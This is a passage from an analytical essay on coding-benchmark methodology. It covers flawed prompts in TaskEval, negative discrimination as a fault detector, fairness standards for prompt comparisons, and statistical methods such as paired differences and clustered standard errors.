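The researchers found no fault in the other four tasks, but one of these is debatable. HumanEval's `filter_integers` must keep only the integers in a list of mixed values. GPT-3.5 usually checked each value with Python's `isinstance`, while CodeLlama used `type`. Only `isinstance` accepts `True` and `False`, which Python treats as a kind of integer. The tests require these values to be left out, so the `isinstance` solution fails. Tambon and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training data. But the prompt doesn't specify how to handle `True` and `False`, and the examples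 in the original docstring don't include them. By OpenAI's definition, the prompt may well be underspecified, which would raise the count to nine of the 12.

Negative discrimination, where a stronger model does worse than a weaker one, can also come from the stronger model's own tendencies rather than from the prompt. In one ClassEval task, the prompt clearly asked the model to add a course to a classroom's list unless the list already contained it. CodeLlama did only that. GPT-3.5, the stronger model, also checked for timetable conflicts, apparently because the class included a method for this, and its program failed.

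### How reliable the warning is

The idea that negative discrimination reveals faulty questions is older than TaskEval. According to *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), Rodriguez and colleagues showed in 2021 that negative discrimination correlates with mistakes in a dataset's labels. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea most thoroughly, using nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

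Their argument starts from the usual practice of summarising a model's performance with a single total score. If that total captures all the information the benchmark gives about a model's ability, then the chance of answering any question correctly must rise with ability. Two quantities that both rise with ability can't be negatively correlated across models. So if the models that answer one question correctly tend to do worse on the others, something is probably wrong with that question.

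Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in each benchmark by this kind of anomaly and had reviewers, most of them experts in the subject, inspect the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. One was a simple arithmetic question where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Overly strict tests in coding benchmarks reject correct solutions in the same way.

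Truong and colleagues used results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark and found that the method became more accurate as the number and variety of models grew. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. TaskEval used only five models, so its finding of eight faults in 12 tasks may be partly due to chance. Tambon and colleagues also didn't inspect a comparison group of tasks with positive discrimination, so their result doesn't show how much more common faults are among the flagged tasks than among other tasks.

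*BenchBench* (2026) found no clear connection between fatal flaws and negative discrimination. Two people checked 150 questions written by six AI systems. The correlation between each system's share of fatally flawed questions and its share with negative discrimination was 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.60 to 1.00. Only five of the 146 questions with complete ratings had a fatal flaw, too few to confirm or rule out a connection.

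The argument from total scores also assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark measures several abilities, sound questions can be negatively correlated. ClassEval includes tasks on databases, trigonometry, file handling and text processing, and a model might be good at one of these and poor at another.

A more serious limitation for coding tasks is that negative discrimination misses faults that don't lower stronger models' scores more than weaker models' scores. If every model fails the Pylint task because none can guess the name `get_annotation`, the task has neither positive nor negative discrimination. If the strongest model has memorized the original fix, as GPT-5.2 had for `edit_only`, it passes while the others fail, so the task has high positive discrimination and appears to measure ability very well. Negative discrimination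 is best at finding prompts that lead a competent programmer to a reasonable but wrong answer, as in the cosine task.

Newer work uses the statistic only to flag items for a closer look. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building benchmarks for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, sends items with negative discrimination for a review of their answers, scoring and wording. It leaves the benchmark scores unchanged.

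### Five older models

A task's difficulty and discrimination are relative to a particular group of models, so both can change when the models do. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Coding Agents Have Converged* with 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, each of which had solved between 2 and 396 of the 500 tasks. They estimated each task's discrimination over the whole group, then looked at the ten best submissions. All ten had solved the same 285 tasks and none had solved another 51, so their results differed on the remaining 164.

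The 164 tasks that still separated the leaders had a mean discrimination of 1.82. The other tasks averaged 2.52, even though they no longer separated the leaders, because they distinguished strong submissions from the weak ones of earlier years. An evaluator who chose tasks by their discrimination in the full group would therefore have favoured tasks useless for comparing the best agents.

TaskEval's five models are far weaker than current ones, which solve nearly all of HumanEval, so most of the differences TaskEval measured on that benchmark would be much smaller today. A current model might notice that `filter_integers` should exclude `True`, or run its cosine program and find the double conversion. Tambon and colleagues recognise part of this problem. On some tasks with high estimated difficulty, all the models did fairly well and the weaker ones did slightly better, and they think adding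 more models could reverse the sign of this difference. The faults they found in the prompts remain, but the numerical estimates need to be measured again before anyone applies them to current models.

### Whether equal removal is equal treatment

Tambon and colleagues removed every example because some show only an ordinary case, while others show exactly how to handle an unusual one. If the examples had stayed, a task with a revealing example would have looked easier than an equally demanding task with a trivial one. The researchers accept that removing examples can make some tasks artificially hard, but they consider it necessary for a fair comparison across tasks.

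Their premise is sound, since examples vary and a few are even wrong. But removing an example also removes whatever it contributed, and this varies just as much. The SQL prompt lost something essential, the only indication of the wording its test appears to require. The same operation improved the `is_sorted` prompt, which gained a clearer statement of its rule about duplicates and lost only examples with which all five models had failed anyway.

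The prompts therefore have the same form, since none contains an example, but some are more complete than others. Completeness matters more for a study of difficulty. If two prompts both state everything their tests check, a difference in scores can reasonably count as a difference in difficulty. If one prompt omits a requirement, its score also depends on how well models guess it.

The order of the steps makes this worse. GPT-4 wrote the level 1 prompts after the examples had been removed from the docstrings, so it couldn't turn an example into a written rule. Levels 2 and 3 draw on the reference solution and may restore a lost requirement, but only if GPT-4 happened to mention it. The manual checks wouldn't necessarily catch a missing requirement, since the researchers were looking for misleading prompts and changes of meaning. To find one, they would have had to compare each prompt with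 the tests.

Removing the examples is easier to defend if the aim is to learn how well models work from a written description alone. Many users supply no examples, so it is useful for them to know which tasks models fail without one. But the SQL result then reflects a combination of task, test and prompt style, so it doesn't show that the programming is hard.

### Hints and equal weights

Because levels 2 and 3 use the reference solution, two-thirds of TaskEval's prompts can contain implementation hints. Like PartialOrderEval's full descriptions, these hints can raise scores without supplying any missing requirement. For `unique`, the hints describe a program that almost any model would write anyway, but for a task that requires an unusual algorithm, they could supply most of the answer.

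Averaging then hides which levels a model succeeded at. Suppose a model writes 30 programs at each level for two tasks. On the first task, all 30 fail at level 1 and all 60 pass at levels 2 and 3. On the second, 20 of the 30 pass at every level. Both tasks score 60/90, or 0.67, and would be assigned the same difficulty if the other models' results were also the same. Yet the first task's level 1 prompt either lacks a requirement or leaves out a method the model can't find by itself, while extra information makes no difference on the second task.

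IRT does not require giving each level the same weight. An evaluator interested in brief requests could give level 1 more weight, or one interested in carrying out a detailed design could give level 3 more, and either choice could change the order of the tasks. Reporting a separate score for each level, as PartialOrderEval does for each amount of detail, would avoid having to choose weights and would show how much each task depends on added information. Tambon and colleagues have released their prompts and generated programs, so others could calculate these scores without running the models again.

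### Other ways to equalise the prompts

An evaluator could keep examples and make them equally informative by listing the behaviours that each task's tests check, then writing examples until each behaviour appears at least once. The SQL task might need one example. The `filter_integers` task would need one that contains `True`, and `is_sorted` would need at least two, one with two copies of a number and one with three. Equal coverage therefore requires different numbers of examples for different tasks.

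With this method, the writer has to work from the tests, so the prompt's examples should use inputs that aren't in the tests to avoid revealing graded answers. Equal coverage gives every task the same kinds of information, but a model may still fail to use some of it, as with the example for `is_sorted`.

A simpler change to TaskEval would be to replace each example in the prompts with a written statement of what it shows. The SQL prompt would then require the query to use `BETWEEN`. As with the requirements lists in SWE-Bench Pro, the writer may add details of the solution that no test checks. Lu and colleagues' technique of breaking one requirement at a time could help check the rewritten prompts. If a careful reader can't tell from the prompt that a deliberately broken program is wrong, the prompt is still missing information.

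Neither method would show how much the original examples mattered. To measure that, an evaluator could run TaskEval's 18 prompts once as they are and once with the benchmark's own examples restored, then compare each task's two scores. This would double the number of programs to 327,600 for the same models and tasks. Scores should rise sharply for a task like the SQL query when its example is restored, but change little for `is_sorted`. The evaluator could then check the tasks with sharp increases for requirements that only the example had supplied.

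## Which comparisons are fair

TaskEval's prompts were equal in form but not in completeness. Prompts can be equal in several senses, and each sense supports different conclusions.

### Four standards

- *Same text:* every model receives exactly the same words, including the system prompt and any few-shot demonstrations.
- *Same kinds of information:* every task's prompt has the same parts, such as a signature, a description and one worked example. The parts may still reveal more about some tasks than about others.
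- *Sufficient information:* the prompt states every behaviour that the hidden tests check, or a competent reader can infer it from the prompt and the repository.
- *Equal access:* the prompt may be incomplete, but every model can get the missing facts from the same source, with the same number of questions.

Suppose two models receive the invented `top_words` prompt from earlier, which doesn't mention capitalization, and a hidden test counts `The` and `the` as one word. Both models have the same text. If every other prompt in the benchmark is also a signature and one sentence, the tasks provide the same kinds of information too. But the prompt is sufficient only if a competent reader would know to ignore capitalization, which is debatable.

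A worked example with both spellings would show the rule, but then this would be the only prompt with an example. The evaluator could instead leave the prompt unchanged and answer the models' questions. Both models could ask the same questions, but only a model that asked about capitals would learn the rule, so the two might work from different information.

### Five comparisons

| Comparison | Standard it needs | Why |
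|---|---|---|
| Two models on the same tasks | Same text | Neither model gets extra help, but the ranking holds only for that prompt |
| Two tasks for one model | Sufficient information | Otherwise a missing requirement looks like difficult programming |
| Two benchmarks | Sufficient information in both, and the same kinds of information | One benchmark may supply requirements or hints that the other leaves out |
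| Two prompt formats | Same kinds of information, matched fact by fact | Otherwise a change in content looks like an effect of the format |
| Models and people | Equal access, starting from the same text | People may know the code already, or be able to ask a colleague |

Giving two models the same prompt is enough to rank them under that prompt. If the prompt omits a requirement, one model may still pass by defaulting to the usual convention or reproducing a memorized copy of the original fix. The ranking then correctly records which model passed more tests, but it doesn't show which one programs better. Comparing programming ability also requires a prompt with enough information to solve the task.

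For a comparison between tasks to be fair, each prompt has to cover what its own tests check. Giving the prompts the same kinds of information doesn't guarantee this, as TaskEval's SQL task showed. Implementation hints also matter, because a hint can make one task easier without adding a requirement.

Scores from two benchmarks are harder to compare fairly when their prompts supply different information. For example, SWE-Bench Pro supplies requirements and interface names that SWE-bench Verified doesn't, and GPT-5's resolution rate on SWE-Bench Pro fell by 17.5 points when these were removed. A lower score on one benchmark could therefore reflect its prompts as much as its tasks.

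For two prompt formats, the evaluator has to check that both contain the same facts, which BigCodeBench's short instructions and long docstrings may not.

For comparisons with people, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving human participants the same instructions, few-shot demonstrations, response format and tools as the models. But people also differ in what they already know about the code. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a repository's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. The AI agents' results fitted the pattern from other tasks when the researchers measured task length by the contractors' time. An agent could therefore match a newcomer and still be far behind a maintainer, even though all three read the same issue.

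Many published human baselines lack the details needed to judge whether a comparison is fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the participants.

### Two tasks whose order reverses

In a hypothetical case, one model attempts two tasks many times. Task A's prompt normally includes a worked example, while task B's has none.

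| | With a worked example | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Task B | Not measured | 0.6 |

With the benchmark's own prompts, A looks easier, at 0.9 against 0.6. If the evaluator removes the example from A's prompt, A looks harder, at 0.4 against 0.6. Both comparisons use the same model, tasks and tests.

Adding an equivalent example to B's prompt would fill the empty cell. The example has to reveal as much about B's tested behaviour as A's example does about A's, so one showing only an ordinary case might not be enough. If B's score rises to 0.95, B is easier both with and without examples, and it looked harder only because its prompt had no example.

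If B stays at 0.6, there is no single order of difficulty. A is harder from the description alone and easier with an example. Averaging over several prompts would hide this. If a share w of the prompts contain the example, A's average score is

0.4 + 0.5w

This exceeds B's 0.6 once w is greater than 0.4. The evaluator's choice of prompts would then determine which task counts as harder.

A's example may help so much because it supplies a requirement that the description omits, or because it clarifies a description that is complete but hard to follow. Measuring B with an example wouldn't show which explanation is right. The evaluator could instead replace A's example with a sentence stating the rule it illustrates. If A's score returns to about 0.9, the model needed the rule rather than the example itself. A reader can then check whether the original description already contained that rule.

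### One wording or many

Even prompts with the same information can produce different model rankings. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) collected about 5,000 instructions for 39 language tasks, none of which involved writing code, and tested 20 models. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written rewordings, at least one pair of wordings produced rankings that mostly disagreed.

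Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many wordings and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the purpose. Someone building an application around one fixed prompt can use each model's best score, while a model's developer should report its average. The two can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best wording but averaged 0.17. Comparing best scores drops the requirement that every model get the same text, so the evaluator should at least put equal effort into finding each model's best prompt.

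For code, these summaries should include only prompt wordings that contain the same information. If some prompts include implementation hints, the best score may come from the prompt that reveals the most about the solution.

A later paper, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), found that strict grading had exaggerated the effect of wording. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, again on tasks other than coding. On a set of science questions, the rankings of four models under different templates had an average correlation of only 0.30 when scored the usual way, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a language model judged the written answers instead. On mathematics problems, where the usual grader already recognised equivalent expressions, it was 0.96 with either method.

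Tests that run a program usually accept different ways of writing it, so they should be less prone to this problem. But when a test compares the text of an SQL query, a reworded prompt can lower the score just by leading the model to write an equally good query in a different form.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested typing errors, extra spaces and punctuation as well as paraphrases. A single change that preserved a prompt's meaning altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, paraphrasing lowered these models' average scores by at most 1.2 points, which agrees with Hua and colleagues' findings. Typing errors and spacing changes within the text lowered them by 7 to 9 points. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, lowering its score by 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once,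 so some of the ranking changes were probably due to chance, especially between models with similar scores.

When a benchmark uses only one prompt wording, adding tasks narrows the error bar around the score for that wording, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do with another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which language models act as graders. In its applications, standard errors that ignored sources of variation such as prompt phrasing and the choice of grader were 53% to 70% too small.

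### Paired differences and flips

A standard error is the typical amount by which a measured average would vary if one repeated the measurement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, he recommends calculating the difference on each task before averaging. The same method works for one model with two prompts. If dᵢ is the score with the new prompt minus the score with the old one on task i, then for n tasks

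standard error of the average difference = √(variance of the dᵢ / n)

Pairing helps because some tasks are hard with either prompt, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

With one program per task, each dᵢ is 1 if the model solves the task only with the new prompt, −1 if it solves it only with the old one, and 0 otherwise. For G gains and L losses, the average difference is (G − L)/n, and its standard error is

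(1/n) × √(G + L − (G − L)²/n)

In Akli and colleagues' deletion experiment, a single model with the average counts on HumanEval (24.0 losses and 4.7 gains) would show an 11.8-point drop, with a standard error of 3.1 and a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 17.9 to a drop of 5.6. Treating the two scores as if they came from different tasks would raise the standard error to 5.1. With the average counts on LiveCodeBench (38.7 losses and 29.4 gains), the drop would be 0.9 points and the interval would run from a drop of 2.4 to a gain of 0.7, so a single model would provide little evidence of any overall effect.

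McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used for RealSWE, uses only the results that change between prompts. If a prompt change has no overall effect, gains and losses should be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 losses and 5 gains is about 0.0005. For 39 losses and 29 gains, it is about 0.28.

Some results would change between runs even if the prompt stayed the same. If a model solves a task with probability p, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p = 0.5. An evaluator should run the original prompt twice and use the number of changed results as a baseline, or generate several programs for each prompt and compare the average pass rates.

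In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this variation in a model's answers from the variation due to the choice of tasks. In most of the paired comparisons he examined, the variation in answers was larger than the variation due to tasks, so averaging several answers per task helped considerably. The table shows his estimates of how large a difference between two models on HumanEval has to be for statistical significance at the 5% level.

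| Method | Difference needed, in points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per task | 8 |
| Paired and averaged | 2 to 4 |

In earlier experiments, many prompt effects on HumanEval were smaller than 8 points. An experiment with one program per task could easily miss an effect that small, or show one that came from chance.

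Making the model always choose its most likely output doesn't solve this. Miller warns that it can change the average score and increase the variation between questions. If a model would solve one question 51% of the time and another 49% of the time, always choosing the likelier answer can make it pass the first and fail the second. A trivial edit to the prompt might then reverse either result.

### Several prompts for one task

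TaskEval wrote 18 prompts for each of HumanEval+'s 164 tasks, or 2,952 in total. A model that fails one prompt for a task will often fail the others, so the 2,952 results aren't independent. If all 18 prompts for a task gave the same result, there would be only 164 independent results, and a standard error calculated from all 2,952 as if they were independent would be too small by a factor of √18, or about 4.2.

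Miller corrects for this by adding a term for how closely results within each group resemble one another:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the uncorrected standard error, N is the total number of results and s̄ is their average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different results, s and s′, from the same group. When results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The corrected standard error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one on a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and three times the uncorrected one on a reading test with many questions per passage.

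A simpler way to compare two kinds of prompt is to average the results for each kind within a task, then analyse one paired difference per task. Tasks from the same repository may also resemble one another, so Kim and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole repositories 10,000 times.

When a study tests many models or prompt changes, some differences will look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Each test had a 5% false-positive rate, but at least one comparison came out significant in 19% of the simulations. With real results from six models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 did afterwards.

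Kim and colleagues found that removing the environment details from bug reports raised one model's resolution rate by 6.2 points. The rise remained significant (p = 0.017) after correction for the four models in that comparison, but it should probably be interpreted with caution. The correction did not cover similar tests they ran for two other fields, and the other three models showed no significant change without those details.

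### When a prompt helps one model more

Two models can respond differently to the same change in a prompt. Statisticians call this an interaction. For models X and Y and two versions of each prompt, it is

(X's score with full prompts − X's score with short prompts) − (Y's score with full prompts − Y's score with short prompts)

If the extra detail helps both models equally, the interaction between model and prompt is zero and the gap between the models stays the same. A large enough interaction can reverse their order, as Kim and colleagues reported for MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus.

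Evaluators should test the interaction itself by combining the four scores for each task into one number. Significance for X but not for Y doesn't show that the effects differ, because they may be nearly the same size and fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. In RealSWE, for example, adding the motivation to feature requests helped DeepSeek V4 Flash significantly but didn't significantly help the other three models. This suggests that the models respond differently but doesn't establish it.

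### Complete requests and sparse ones

The argument for self-contained tasks is that a failure is easier to interpret. If the prompt covers everything the tests check, a failure means the model overlooked a requirement or couldn't implement it. Evaluators can also compare one task with another and trace a change in score to a change in the model. The drawback is that someone else has already decided what the program should do, and may have included hints about how to write it.

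Cursor argues for sparse tasks because interpreting a short request is part of the job. A benchmark that removes this work can favour a model that follows long instructions well but interprets short ones badly. Detailed requests are realistic too, since about a third of the opening messages that Kim and colleagues collected were plans that Claude Code had generated.

Another invented example shows why models can rank differently on the two kinds of task. Suppose every sparse request omits one requirement, and a model that guesses it wrong always fails. Suppose also that guessing correctly and programming correctly are independent.

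| | Correct programs from complete requests | Missing requirement guessed correctly | Correct programs from sparse requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Model Y | 60% | 80% | 48% |

X leads Y by 20 points on complete requests and trails it by 8 on sparse ones. Both rankings are correct, because complete requests test only implementation, while sparse ones also test interpretation. A team that writes detailed specifications should prefer X, and one that sends short messages and rarely answers questions should prefer Y.

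The score on sparse prompts measures interpretation only if an agent that interprets the prompt well can pass. If the missing detail is an arbitrary function name, even an expert would have to guess it. The evaluator therefore has to make sure that the agent can find the detail in the repository, that the grader accepts every reasonable choice, or that the agent can ask.

RealSWE partly meets this condition. Where SWE-Bench Pro supplied an interface section with function names, Kim and colleagues gave it to the agent unchanged, separately from the shortened request. This should prevent many failures caused by mismatched names, but the tests can still check behaviour that the request no longer describes.

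With the sparse requests, the gap between the best and worst of the seven models narrowed from 19.8 to 15.8 points, but the range among four models with similar original scores widened from 1.7 to 3.3 points. This may reflect differences in how the models interpreted the requests, but each model's score also varied between runs, typically by one or two points. Running both versions of every task with the same tests at least shows how much each model's score drops when the request gets shorter.

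### What to disclose

Readers can't judge which standard a comparison meets without seeing what the models received. Mizrahi and colleagues noted that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini didn't disclose their evaluation prompts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, including any differences between the human and AI versions of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with that standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently.

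A report on a coding evaluation should include:

- The exact prompts, with the system prompt, function names and any text that the agent software adds. If publishing every task would let future models train on it, the evaluator can publish the template and some complete samples.
- The examples shown to the model, separating worked examples from few-shot demonstrations. The report should also state whether any example is one of the grading tests.
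- The source of every added detail, such as the user, the repository, the tests or the gold patch. If a language model wrote the additions, readers need to know whether it saw the solution.
- Results at each level of information, with the number of tasks, the standard errors, and the gains and losses between levels. Wang also asks benchmark maintainers to release the result for every question, ideally with several answers per question, so that others can calculate paired differences.
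- Exclusions, with the number of tasks removed, the reasons, and any differences between those tasks and the rest. Kim and colleagues report that their 381 selected tasks had larger gold patches than the 848 excluded ones, averaging 134 changed lines against 94. They also explain why they left out DeepSWE. Only 19 of its 113 tasks contained every field they needed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of those 19 with the original prompts, so shortening the prompts couldn't have lowered its score.
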